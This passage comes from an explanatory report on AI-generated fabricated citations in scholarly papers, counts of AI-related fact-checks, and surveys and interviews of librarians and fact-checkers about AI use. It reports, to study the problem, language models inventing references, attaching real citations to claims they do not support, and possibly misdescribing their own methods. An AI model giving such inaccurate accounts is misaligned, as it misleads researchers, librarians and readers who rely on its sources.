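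The two numbers differ so much partly because the *Lancet* figure counts 4,046 specific references, each of which a librarian could look up, while Zhao and colleagues calculate a statistical excess and can't say which of the unmatched references make it up. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. For instance, recent papers cite recent work, some of which may not have been indexed yet, although a final search of Google Scholar should have reduced this problem. The researchers also compared only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed as genuine, which would lower the estimate. The true figure for biomedicine is probably well above the *Lancet* count and may be below the other estimate, and nothing published so far narrows the range much.

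Smaller audits also found an increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three conferences on computational linguistics, the field that studies language models, and found nearly 300 with at least one nonexistent reference. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. *Testing Our Foundations* reports three confirmed fabrications in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

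Those last figures are low because the researchers confirmed each case by hand. Their software flagged 464 candidates across the whole collection, but they were sure of only 30. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, measured the same difficulty by running five free reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive program, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At that rate, an editor who ran it on 10,000 PubMed Central references, 27 of them fabricated, would catch 26 but have to check about 5,000 genuine ones by hand.

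### One librarian and 14 references

Publishers had done nothing about 98.4 percent of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues finished their audit. A fabricated reference may come to light when a reader tries to find the article.

Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, checked the references in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery after a colleague could not find two of them. The paper was in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. Waite told Retraction Watch that recent articles are usually easy to find. She opened the journal issues where the two should have been and found different articles. She then searched for the rest of the list and found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

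The author said she had submitted the wrong draft. She said she had used AI among other tools while revising, and had left in some doubtful references to verify later. She sent Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 sources, but its reporters could confirm only four. After further questions, she sent a third list of 25, all apparently real. She said the paper's claims remained unchanged.

That last remark is more worrying than the original mistake, because if an author can replace nearly all the references without changing a sentence, the new list may be full of works that don't support the text, even though all 25 exist.

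Editors disagree about what should happen to such papers. In a commentary on the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated sources, and would correct the rest. Topaz's rule is fairer to authors who made one careless mistake, but it requires someone to judge how much the argument depends on each reference, which takes much longer than checking whether the reference exists.

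### Which journals AI cites correctly

At the University of Michigan, a librarian and chemistry instructors asked students in two courses to write essays with ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot, and to check every citation the chatbot proposed. The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* reports that 47 percent of the 456 citations had at least one fabricated element, most often the year, volume or issue. Many of those citations would still have led a patient searcher to a real article, since the title was wrong in only about a quarter of references.

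The chatbots' citations were more likely to be accurate when they were to the *Nature* family of journals or to articles mentioned often on Wikipedia and in the media. Citations to specialist chemistry journals, which the students needed most, had more errors. This pattern fits what Kalai and colleagues say about facts that appear only once in the training text, because a well-known paper appears there many times.

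A librarian could reasonably be more suspicious of a reference to a specialist journal than of one to *Nature*, but a famous author's name offers no similar reassurance. When Zhao and colleagues matched the names in untraceable references to real researchers, those researchers had on average 69 percent more publications than the people named in comparable genuine references. Models seem to attach invented titles to well-known researchers.

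Checking often took a student more than an hour, and fabricated references still remained in 49 percent of the final reports, even though the students had instructions to remove them. Of the citations that students confirmed as real, only 58 percent were relevant to the essay.

### Real works that do not support the claim

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" and its subject "low-hanging fruit". He told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are not wholly invented but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and that nobody can yet detect these on a large scale. Zhao and colleagues similarly say of their own work that the more common fault is a real citation attached to a claim it does not support.

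Tests of AI output support them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations, then measured whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the statement. For 12 of the models, more than 94 percent of links worked. For each of the leading commercial models, more than 80 percent of the pages were relevant. But the share of statements that the cited page supported ranged from 24 percent for the worst model, which is free to download, to 77 percent for the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best score today may be higher.

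*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier test. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30 percent of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. The same paper describes a possible reason. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether it attaches a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. If so, readers can infer little from a well-formed citation about how the model produced the statement.

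So web search has shifted the errors from fabricated citations towards unsupported ones. Hosseini's claim about published papers is still a judgement, though, because these tests measured what models produce, and authors may fix some of the errors before they publish. Long before chatbots, authors also cited papers they had misread or never read. Measuring how much AI has added would require a count of unsupported citations from before 2023, like the baseline Zhao and colleagues had for missing titles, and that would mean reading a great many papers.

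### Lupa's counts of AI-related fact-checks

Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, published two counts in 2026. For the first, it searched Google's Fact Check Explorer, a free search engine for published fact-checks, and collected 1,294 checks in at least ten languages that involved AI. Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reports 160 checks for 2023, 578 for 2025 and 205 for the first three months of 2026. Ferreira also reports that 81.2 percent of the total date from January 2024 or later, which leaves about 268 for 2024. The annual number rose by about two-thirds in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. If the early 2026 rate held all year, the number would rise by about another 40 percent.

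No figure exists for the total number of checks the Explorer listed in those years, so this count can't be expressed as a share of all checks. Some of the increase could come from more fact-checkers supplying their work to Google. Of the checks counted, 427 are in English, 198 in Spanish and 111 in Portuguese. This split probably reflects where fact-checkers work and what Lupa searched for at least as much as where people post fakes.

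The second count, which includes shares, covers Lupa's own work in Brazil. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports 39 AI-made fakes in 2024, or 4.6 percent of Lupa's checks that year, and 159 in 2025, or 25 percent. The number rose by 308 percent, roughly quadrupling, and the share became more than five times as large.

Lupa found 39 AI fakes in 2024, or 4.6 percent of its checks, which implies a total of about 848 checks. It found 159 in 2025, or 25 percent, which implies about 636. Lupa therefore published about a quarter fewer checks in 2025. If it had published 848 again, the 159 fakes would have made up about 19 percent. The other six percentage points come from the smaller total.

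Agência Brasil does not explain the drop. One possible cause is a lack of money, since Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) describes continuing losses among the world's fact-checking projects under funding pressure. Another is that AI fakes take longer to check, so the same staff finish fewer articles.

Lupa may also have been looking in different places. WhatsApp appeared in almost 90 percent of its cases in 2024 and 46 percent in 2025, while the short-video services TikTok and Kwai became more important. Lupa takes this to mean that false material has spread to more platforms. But if Lupa started watching more short videos, it would probably find more AI-generated video even if Brazilians posted no more of it than before.

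The kind of fake also changed, which a smaller total can't explain. In 2024 Lupa mostly found scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements of fraudulent websites. In 2025 almost 45 percent of the AI items had an ideological slant, up from 33 percent, and the number of political fakes rose from about 13 to about 70. President Lula was the target of 36 and former president Jair Bolsonaro of 33.

### The European monthly shares

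The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, publishes a similar share every month. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, explained in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Who you gonna call?* that EDMO sends its member fact-checkers a questionnaire about the false stories they found the previous month and adds up the answers.

Henk van Ess, a trainer in online research, publishes a third set of figures on the site ImageWhisperer. His program queries Google's fact-check database with broad search terms, and Google's Gemini model sorts the results. The table lists these figures beside Lupa's, with totals for Lupa calculated from its percentages.

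| Source | Period | AI-related checks | All checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupa (Brazil) | 2024 | 39 | about 848 | 4.6% |
| Lupa (Brazil) | 2025 | 159 | about 636 | 25% |
| EDMO | October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 12% |
| EDMO | December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 16% |
| EDMO | June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15% |
| ImageWhisperer | April 2026 | 291 | 867 | 34% |
| ImageWhisperer | May 2026 | 94 | 379 | 25% |

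EDMO (2025) called October's 12 percent share a record, and the share reached a new record in December. June 2026 had the same number of AI-related checks as October, 210, but the share was three percentage points higher because the members published 361 fewer checks in total.

Part of the change in totals comes from a difference in who filled in the questionnaire. According to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026), 32 organisations contributed in June and 38 in December. The number of checks involving AI rose from 210 to 252, but the average per organisation barely changed. In both months, each organisation averaged about 42 checks, of which between six and seven involved AI.

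The share also changes with the news, so the figure for a month with a World Cup is a poor guide to the next month's. The share fell in May 2026, then rose four percentage points in June. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans in the stands, many of them sexualised. One showed a supporter dressed as Hitler at a Germany match.

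Lupa's 25 percent is well above all the European figures, but this does not show that Brazilians see more AI fakes than Europeans do. One organisation's choices determine the Brazilian figure, while the European figures are averages across more than 30 organisations with different habits.

### A share of checks is not a share of content

None of these figures measures prevalence, meaning how much of what people see online is AI-made and false. Suppose a platform carries a million posts in a month. Ten thousand are false, and 500 of those are AI-made, which is 5 percent of the false posts and 0.05 percent of all posts. Fact-checkers have time to check 100 false posts, so they pick the ones that spread fastest or could do the most harm. Because striking videos spread quickly, 25 of the 100 are AI-made, a share of 25 percent. The next month they have staff for only 60 checks and drop the duller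 written claims first, so 24 of the 60 involve AI. The AI share of their checks has risen to 40 percent, even though the mix of posts on the platform is the same.

Databases also leave out some fact-checks. Google's index contains only those that publishers have labelled with a particular code. Steve Hayes, who edits the American site The Dispatch, told the Duke Reporters' Lab that it still publishes articles containing fact-checks but has not been labelling them as fact-checks, so a search for labelled checks would probably miss them. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) recorded 56 percent fewer claims in May than in April. Fact-checkers are unlikely to have cut their work by more than half in one month, and the number of lies people told is even less likely to have fallen that much, so most of the fall probably came from the index or the way the program searched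 it.

A fake that nobody recognises never enters an archive, or enters it as genuine. This probably happens, because detection tools are unreliable, but the archives can't be used to measure how often. If image generators improved until checkers recognised only half as many fakes, the number in the archives would fall even as the problem grew. To measure prevalence, researchers would have to check a random sample of posts, including those that fact-checkers wouldn't normally choose, and they would still undercount fakes convincing enough to pass as genuine.

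## Surveys of librarians and fact-checkers

Archives of fact-checks contain finished articles but very little about how many people wrote them or which tools they used, so researchers have to ask the staff. IFCN's February 2026 survey is the strongest of either profession because most IFCN members answered. Surveys of librarians have reached a much smaller share of the profession, and a campaign group ran one of them.

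### AI tools in fact-checking organisations

From 3 to 15 February 2026, IFCN surveyed every organisation that had signed its code of principles, asking about 2025. Of the 141 that took part, 137 answered most of the questions about AI. Among these, 53.3 percent had made AI tools part of their workflow, and another 27.7 percent had tested tools without adopting them. 5.1 percent used no AI, down from 20 percent in IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025).

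Research was the most common use, at 77.4 percent, followed by translation at 55.5 percent. More organisations use AI for research than say they have adopted it, so at least 33 of the 137 must use it for research without counting it as part of their workflow. For example, their reporters might ask a chatbot for background before starting a check.

Half of the organisations (50.4 percent) had formal guidelines for using AI, up from 32 percent a year earlier, and another 27 percent were writing some. Although more fact-checkers took up AI that year, the share who expected it to take the lead in their work over the next three years fell from 12.9 percent to 5.8 percent. Another 73 percent expected it to play a supporting role. They named ethical or editorial concerns most often as an obstacle (54 percent), followed by high costs (48.9 percent) and a shortage of reliable tools (44.5 percent).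 More than a third also complained of poor support for languages other than English.

IFCN also asked whether organisations tell readers when they have made significant use of AI in a fact-check. Of the 130 that answered, 40 percent said yes, 4.6 percent said no, and 51.5 percent said the question did not apply to them. IFCN concludes that openness towards readers lags behind internal policy. But 52 of the 58 organisations that answered yes or no, about nine in ten, said they tell readers.

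The 67 "not applicable" answers are harder to interpret, because at least 60 of the organisations that gave them use AI for something. They may use it only for chores such as translating a source, and not consider that significant. A reader might disagree, since a mistranslated quotation can change a verdict.

Fact-checkers also have to deal with other people's use of AI. Deepfakes and other synthetic media were a major challenge for 49.6 percent of organisations and a moderate one for 42.3 percent. These are opinions about difficulty, and a small share of the work can take up a lot of staff attention, so they don't conflict with EDMO's finding that AI featured in only 12 to 16 percent of European fact-checks in late 2025.

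### More readers, fewer staff

In 2025, 38.3 percent of the organisations cut full-time staff and 23.4 percent added some. The year before, 14.9 percent had cut staff and 42.6 percent had added some. Revenue fell at 45.3 percent of organisations. Meta, which pays fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms, announced in January 2025 that it would end this programme in the United States. The programme supplied an average of 34.3 percent of the organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5 percent.

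Fact-checkers had more tools but fewer colleagues. Their audiences mostly grew, with 62 percent of organisations gaining readers or viewers and 13.9 percent losing them. Audience size is an imperfect measure of demand, because a popular video can attract many viewers without giving fact-checkers more claims to check. The organisations also covered fewer subjects. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 percent, and the share fell for every other topic on IFCN's list too. IFCN does not know whether the organisations ran short of staff or chose to narrow their work.

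The published figures don't show whether the organisations that adopted AI were the ones that cut staff, so we can't conclude from them that AI replaced the missing staff. Of 141 organisations, about 73 had adopted AI and about 54 had cut staff, so it is arithmetically possible that none did both. The loss of Meta's money is a simpler explanation for many of the cuts.

A probable change in the sample also weakens the comparison with 2024. The share of organisations with more than 30 full-time employees doubled, from 7.8 to 15.6 percent, in a year when more organisations shrank than grew. A few may have expanded past 30, but more likely a different mix of organisations answered. Larger organisations probably find it easier to write AI guidelines, so this change may explain some of the increase in guidelines. It probably can't explain the fall in the share of organisations without AI, from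 20 to 5.1 percent, because that fall is too large.

About 45 of the network's roughly 182 members did not answer the AI questions. The share of adopters would be about 65 percent if all of them had adopted AI and about 40 percent if none had. Many fact-checkers do not belong to the network. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted 443 active fact-checking projects worldwide, more than twice the network's membership, although the Lab notes that its methods differ somewhat from IFCN's. Organisations that had closed by February 2026 could not take part either, so the field probably lost more staff than these answers suggest.

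### A campaign group's survey of library workers

The Library Freedom Project, which campaigns against uncritical adoption of AI, collected 555 survey responses from workers in all types of libraries over three weeks in September and October 2025. In the preliminary results, 57.9 percent of respondents said their library had no AI policy, 17.9 percent said it had one, and 24.4 percent said it was working on one (Wilson, 2026, *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*).

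*LFP* (Guild, 2025), a post to a discussion group for academic librarians, reproduced the group's invitation to take the survey. In it, the group said that the survey reflected its "skeptical approach toward AI adoption" and concentrated on possible harms. The group added that anyone who wanted a survey about how great AI is could surely find one elsewhere, which gave librarians who like AI little reason to continue.

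When respondents then chose their concerns from a list the group supplied, 90.8 percent chose misinformation and fakes, and 85.9 percent chose inaccuracy and hallucination. Because of how the group found its respondents, these figures are of little use for estimating how many librarians have these concerns.

The policy figure is more trustworthy because sceptics and enthusiasts can equally well report whether their library has a policy. It still describes workers rather than libraries, since ten colleagues at one library would count ten times. People whose library has no policy may also have been more willing to answer a survey from a group that helps libraries write them.

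Respondents also mentioned, in their own words, patrons who asked for citations or books that came from AI. Wilson lists this as a theme but does not say how many people raised it, so the theme does not show how common such requests are.

### Surveys of library directors

OCLC, the organisation that runs WorldCat, emailed 5,670 directors of American public and academic libraries between 3 and 12 March 2026. *What 698 library leaders are telling us about AI* reports that 16 percent of the public library directors and 9 percent of the academic library directors answered. Of the 698 respondents, 24 percent used AI daily, 40 percent occasionally, and 36 percent rarely or never. Thirty-three percent were more concerned than excited about AI in their library, while 13 percent were more excited than concerned.

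OCLC gives a margin of error of three percentage points. That accounts for chance in who answered, but not for the possibility that directors interested in AI are more likely to open an email about it. Nearly nine in ten directors did not reply, so this second source of error could be much larger.

The differences by library size are hard to dismiss. Among directors of large research libraries in the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), 67 percent used AI every day, compared with 14 percent at small public libraries. Fifty-four percent of the small public library directors said their library had never discussed AI in a structured way, while no ARL director said so.

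Discussion of AI does not always lead to rules, and only 7 percent of all the directors said they gave staff clear direction on using it. *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries* (2026) reports that ARL's own poll of its members in January 2026 also found gaps in governance and uneven readiness among staff.

The research organisation Ithaka S+R had a better response rate for its *US Library Survey 2025*. It contacted 1,349 deans and directors at four-year, non-profit colleges and universities between 3 November and 19 December 2025, and 483 of them (36 percent) completed the questionnaire. The survey did not cover public libraries or community colleges. Elsevier, a publisher that sells journals to the surveyed libraries, sponsored the survey and disclosed this in its *Key highlights from the 2025 Ithaka S+R US Library Survey* (2026).

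Of these leaders, 40 percent said their library used AI to help people find material, and 29 percent said it used AI in research support. Twenty-four percent said their library used no AI for internal work or services. The share reporting no such use was 40 percent at colleges that mainly award bachelor's degrees and 14 percent at universities that award doctorates.

Leaders whose libraries used no AI could give more than one reason. Half said other things mattered more, 48 percent said staff lacked the skills, 46 percent said staff lacked the time, and 46 percent cited ethical or moral opposition.

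Over the previous three years, 49 percent of academic libraries eliminated vacant positions and 27 percent added positions. Half of those that cut posts or hours did so in front-line services, which deal directly with patrons. Over the next five years, 31 percent of library leaders plan to add positions in AI and machine learning, while 20 percent plan to add front-line positions and 19 percent expect to reduce them.

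Although 83 percent of the leaders expect more demand for teaching about AI, only 31 percent said their staff already did very well at helping students judge AI-generated content. A specialist who builds AI services for the library may not be the person who teaches students to do this.

### Science and engineering librarians

*Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Library* (Lewis, Cline and colleagues, 2026), published through the American Society for Engineering Education, reports results from a survey that closed on 17 June 2024. The researchers recruited American academic librarians through professional mailing lists and received 289 responses. The paper covers the 71 respondents who work with science and engineering departments. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

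Just over half of the 71 respondents had brought AI into consultations with researchers, and two-thirds had brought it into classes. One librarian who avoided the subject had no direction from superiors and wrote that discussing it "almost feels taboo". Only 8.7 percent mentioned official guidance from their institution, but the question was open-ended, so some people may have left out guidance that existed.

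Lewis and colleagues also report one result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that the largest group of respondents described their institution's stance on AI as positive, but in the results the largest group is "mixed", at 32 percent, with "positive" at 25 percent. The detailed breakdown is probably correct. Either way, the questionnaire still listed Google Bard among the chatbots, so the answers are more useful as a record of 2024 than as a guide to current practice.

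The table sets out the main figures from all five surveys.

| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Response rate | Use of AI | Policy or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFCN | February 2026 | 141 fact-checking organisations, 71 countries | 77.5% | 53.3% in workflow, 5.1% none | 50.4% have formal guidelines |
| Library Freedom Project, from Wilson | September to October 2025 | 555 library workers | unknown | no figure | 17.9% have a policy, 57.9% do not |
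| OCLC | March 2026 | 698 US library directors | 16% public, 9% academic | 24% of directors use it daily | 7% give clear direction |
| Ithaka S+R | November to December 2025 | 483 US academic library leaders | 36% | 24% of libraries use none | no figure |
| Lewis and colleagues | May to June 2024 | 71 US science and engineering librarians | unknown | 52% brought it into consultations | 8.7% mentioned official guidance |

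The last column suggests that fact-checkers are well ahead of libraries in writing rules. The questions differ, but the gap between 50.4 and 17.9 percent is probably too wide to be explained by wording alone. Fact-checking organisations are mostly small, and IFCN already requires them to publish their methods. A public library may have to wait for a city or county to decide.

### Whether directors and front-line staff disagree

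Wilson describes the answers to the Library Freedom Project's survey as overwhelmingly negative, and says that respondents saw managers adopting AI uncritically because of hype. One respondent wrote that they felt everyone else loved AI, but few of the directors who answered OCLC's survey did. Of those directors, 72 percent agreed that staff felt comfortable raising concerns, though OCLC did not ask the staff themselves, so its survey cannot confirm this.

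Differences in how the surveys recruited respondents could alone produce much of this apparent disagreement. Suppose 300 of 1,000 library workers oppose AI. If a group sceptical of AI invites all 1,000 to take a survey, and one in five opponents but only one in 50 of the others respond, the survey will have 60 opponents among 74 respondents, or 81 percent opposition. If the same workers received a neutral invitation and one in ten of each group responded, the survey would show 30 percent opposition.

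Nearly all of the 71 respondents to Lewis and colleagues' survey did reference work or teaching, and they had answered an invitation that wasn't part of a campaign. Of these librarians, 32 percent felt positive about AI and 23 percent negative. They were more favourable than OCLC's directors, whereas the Library Freedom Project's results would suggest the opposite. The survey's earlier date and its respondents' scientific specialism may explain some of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that front-line staff like AI more than their managers do.

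Asking both groups the same questions in one survey allows a fairer comparison. Clarivate, which sells databases and AI products to libraries, ran such a survey in June and July 2025 and analysed 2,032 responses from around the world. Clarivate's *Pulse of the Library 2025* (2025) found that 43 percent of senior librarians were confident in their understanding of AI, compared with 36 percent of junior ones. Among academic librarians, 41 percent of senior staff said their library actively encouraged people to develop AI skills, compared with 31 percent of librarians.

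These differences are modest, and they concern confidence and training rather than approval of AI. Clarivate advertised the survey openly, including by email and social media, so its sample has its own bias. But managers and staff could both take the same survey, so the ten-point gap in reported encouragement is the best evidence that they see the same workplace differently. A dean may count announcing a training programme as encouragement, while a librarian with no time to attend may not.

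Directors also see less of the reference desk. Those who answered Ithaka S+R's survey spent an average of 47 percent of their time on administration and 10 percent on serving people directly. A director could easily know what an AI subscription costs without knowing how often patrons ask for books that don't exist.

The two groups largely agree on staffing. Of the leaders Ithaka S+R surveyed, 57 percent said a lack of staff capacity was a main obstacle to change. *Survey Results* (Hargadon, 2026) covers 1,521 library workers who responded between February and May 2026, most of them in public libraries and 46 percent in front-line roles. Forty-eight percent said their library did not have enough staff for its work, and 30 percent said it did. The survey was not about AI, and respondents more often had to deal with homelessness and mental health crises, so the shortage can't be blamed on fabricated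 citations. But it leaves many libraries with little time to deal with them.

### No survey measured the time

None of these surveys measured how many minutes a librarian spends on a request or a fact-checker spends on a check. OCLC's directors named efficiency and saved time as the main benefits of AI, while some of the Library Freedom Project's respondents complained of wasting time trying to make AI efficient. Both groups could be right, because AI may save a director an hour on a report and make a reference librarian spend an hour looking for a nonexistent article.

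The gap matters more as libraries set targets. Clarivate (2026) found that 58 percent of survey respondents had staff productivity as a primary goal for AI. A library that never recorded how long its work took before AI will find it hard to tell whether it has met that goal. A reference desk could get a useful estimate by recording, for every request over a month, the minutes spent, whether the requested source existed, and whether the reference came from AI.

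Dana Laird and Alicia Marrese of the State University of New York at Brockport and Jamia Williams of the University of Utah came closest to directly studying requests for fabricated articles. They ran two surveys of academic library workers, one for interlibrary loan staff and one for reference librarians. According to their invitation, which Edwards (2025) shared in *Call for Participation*, the surveys would close on 17 September 2025 and the findings would help show how common such requests are. More than a year later, the three researchers do not appear to have published any results.

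Interlibrary loan staff are good to survey because their departments usually keep records of every request, including unfilled ones. If respondents consulted those records, the results could supply the total that reports from reference desks lack. If they answered from memory in the 10 to 15 minutes suggested in the invitation, the results would be estimates and may overcount strange requests, which are easier to remember than ordinary ones.

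## Interviews with fact-checkers: what they give to AI and what they keep

Most fact-checking organisations told IFCN that they had at least tried AI. The survey could not explain why a fact-checker will let software transcribe a speech but not judge whether it is true, so several research teams have asked fact-checkers directly. For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026), Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some only typed questions into a chatbot, while others worked for organisations with their own AI systems or a chatbot for the public. The interviewees described language models as assistants in work that people direct.

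The interviews took place between May and September 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Bozkurt and colleagues recruited only people who worked for IFCN signatories and already used generative AI in their jobs, according to the appendix to a companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). The study therefore shows how fact-checkers who use AI divide the work between themselves and the tools, but not how many fact-checkers avoid AI or have given it up.

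### Transcription, translation and claim detection

Transcription is an easy job to give to AI because fact-checkers can compare the transcript with the recording. If the software transcribes a minister's "fifteen" as "fifty", a checker who plays back the sentence before quoting it will catch the error in seconds.

Translation is riskier because people often need it when nobody in the office reads the language. *Fact-checking* (Fengler, 2026) describes research presented at a German conference that year, in which fact-checkers used AI to transcribe and translate public statements while looking for claims. A rough translation is enough to decide whether a speech deserves attention, but if the verdict depends on one word, someone who knows the language should read the original.

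*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) gives the best account of how fact-checkers use AI to detect claims. It draws on interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents, held in June and July 2024. Six of the ten used AI tools to watch social media or live debates for claims worth checking. Most did not care how the tools worked, because they could ignore a bad suggestion. People still choose which claims to check. At one Nigerian organisation, for example, reporters propose claims, an editor reviews them before anyone starts research, and assignments are made at a weekly meeting.

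### Full Fact's claim monitoring

Full Fact built a monitoring system that fact-checkers in other countries also use. It takes in broadcasts, news sites and social media posts, and turns speech into text. It splits the text into sentences and labels each by the kind of claim it makes, such as a quantity, a prediction or a statement about cause and effect. It also compares new sentences with claims fact-checkers have already examined, so it can alert staff when a politician repeats one. A fact-checker then reads the passage around the sentence and decides whether to pursue it.

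After watching the tool during live debates, the Nigerian editor thought it picked sentences with figures or words such as "highest" and "lowest". This theory may be wrong, but it helped the editor judge the tool's suggestions.

A 90-minute debate at 150 words a minute contains about 900 sentences of 15 words each. If the software flags 60 of them, a checker can read those in a few minutes, so it hardly matters if 40 are useless. Missed claims are a bigger problem, because staff who read only the alerts will never see them. If the Nigerian editor's theory is right, "the minister knew about the leak" might not trigger an alert, although it could matter more than a wrong unemployment figure. This is a good reason for someone to watch the debate as well.

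### Earlier fact-checks and new evidence

Bozkurt and colleagues report that their interviewees also use AI to find out whether anyone has already checked a claim. The software can match differently worded versions of the same claim, which an ordinary keyword search may miss. A person still has to decide whether the old verdict applies, because a sentence like "Crime fell last year" may have been true in 2023 and false in 2025.

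Fact-checkers have more trouble using AI to gather evidence. Six of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed described bad experiences with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. A Ukrainian journalist's team had tested ChatGPT with many questions about the country's public figures and received wrong answers. Chatbots with web search have improved since then. An American journalist in the same study said that if an AI tool listed its sources, she would open each one to make sure it supported the tool's answer. This precaution is still sensible, and it would catch unsupported citations as well as fabricated ones.

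Chatbots were more useful for searching evidence a person had already found. The director of a Polish organisation uploaded long documents to ChatGPT and asked questions about them. The checker has chosen the source and can look up the passage, so a false answer is easier to catch than when the chatbot answers an open question. It is harder to notice when the chatbot has missed a relevant page.

The interviewees wanted court documents, official statistics and original recordings, whereas, according to Warren and colleagues, automated fact-checking systems mostly relied on news reports, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks, which are easier for software to process. Sometimes no document contains the answer. The Ukrainian journalist could not verify a number in a claim herself, so she asked environmental experts whether it was realistic.

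### Verdicts, drafts and public chatbots

Fact-checkers still decide the verdict themselves. At one Polish organisation, the whole team must agree before an article appears, because people with different views are more likely to notice one another's biases. Interviewees doubted that software could handle a claim that was partly true, or a quotation whose meaning depended on local politics. For the companion paper, Bozkurt and colleagues asked a fact-checker from southern Asia about AI that drafts Community Notes, the notes that users of a platform add to posts. The fact-checker said that AI could assist but that human judgment should guide the final decision. Other interviewees took the same view of their own work.

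Fact-checkers are more relaxed about using AI for writing. Five of the ten people in the study by Warren and colleagues were not native English speakers and sometimes used chatbots to improve their English, edit articles or write summaries. A Zimbabwean fact-checker had ChatGPT turn finished articles into video scripts. The Polish director asked it to find weaknesses in an argument. In all these cases a person has already done the research and can check the new text against it, which is necessary because a summary can turn "no evidence supports this" into "this is false".

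Public chatbots are different because they answer readers directly. Bozkurt, in *Fact-Checking in the Digital Age*, gives the example of FactBot, from the American fact-checking site Snopes. FactBot searches Snopes' 30-year archive of articles and answers users' questions with citations. People researched and edited the articles, but no editor can review each answer before the user sees it. An organisation that runs such a chatbot therefore has less control over the answers than over its own articles. The citations partly make up for this because users can open the articles, though many probably won't.

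### What fact-checkers complain about

The fact-checkers Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with fabricated sources as librarians. A false reference wastes a fact-checker's time, and if it gets into print, it damages an organisation whose business is accuracy.

They also complained that AI output is uncertain. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can call a claim "false" on Monday and "misleading" on Tuesday. The company that runs the model may also have replaced it between the two answers. Asking several times shows whether the answers are consistent, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

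Fact-checkers often cannot trace a chatbot's answer to its source, even when the chatbot supplies a link. If they cannot tell whether a number came from a statistics office or an anonymous forum, they cannot publish it.

Tools also work less well in some languages and accents. Half of the people in the study by Warren and colleagues said many tools were less reliable for languages other than English or for non-Western accents. The Nigerian editor speaks English, but transcription software could not follow his accent. A fact-checker in Argentina had better results with a transcription tool made there. Two interviewees said deepfakes in their languages were also worse, and so easier to recognise. That was in 2024, and this advantage is unlikely to last as generators improve.

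Cost makes these differences worse, because organisations in poorer countries often depend on free tools. Even in Mediterranean Europe, only seven of the fact-checking organisations studied in *Mapeando los usos y percepciones de la IA* (36.8 percent) had built their own. The study names lack of funding and insecure jobs among the obstacles. But a Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that her organisation used free image-recognition tools for another reason, so that readers could run the same test.

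### Explanations that a reader can follow

That Polish organisation was applying the IFCN rule that readers must be able to replicate a check. Warren and colleagues found that nearly everyone they interviewed judged explanations by this standard. One interviewee compared it to a maths class in which pupils must show their work. Fact-checkers also want an AI tool to show how it reached its answer.

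Many tools give a confidence score instead. The Polish director asked what the difference between 65 and 74 percent confidence was supposed to mean. Another Polish fact-checker said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, and that he would rather have the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. He could investigate a reason like that, but not a bare score. The research that Fengler describes found that fact-checkers also struggle to explain to readers what "60–70% AI-generated" means.

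The fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues asked for evidence they could inspect. If a tool labels a video as fake, they wanted it to give the times where something looks wrong, so that they could examine those frames and show them to readers. If it checks a written claim, they wanted it to list its sources and mark the passages it used.

They also wanted to know how the tool had searched. The American journalist had once received a 20-page academic paper on deep learning as an explanation, and thought few journalists would understand it. She would have preferred a statement that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. Seven of the ten wanted to know who had made a tool or what data it was trained on, to help them guess where it might fail.

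Interviewees disagreed about whether a tool's explanation had to describe what really happened inside the software. Three would accept a simplified account if readers could follow it. The American journalist worried, reasonably, that a tool might hallucinate the description of its own method.

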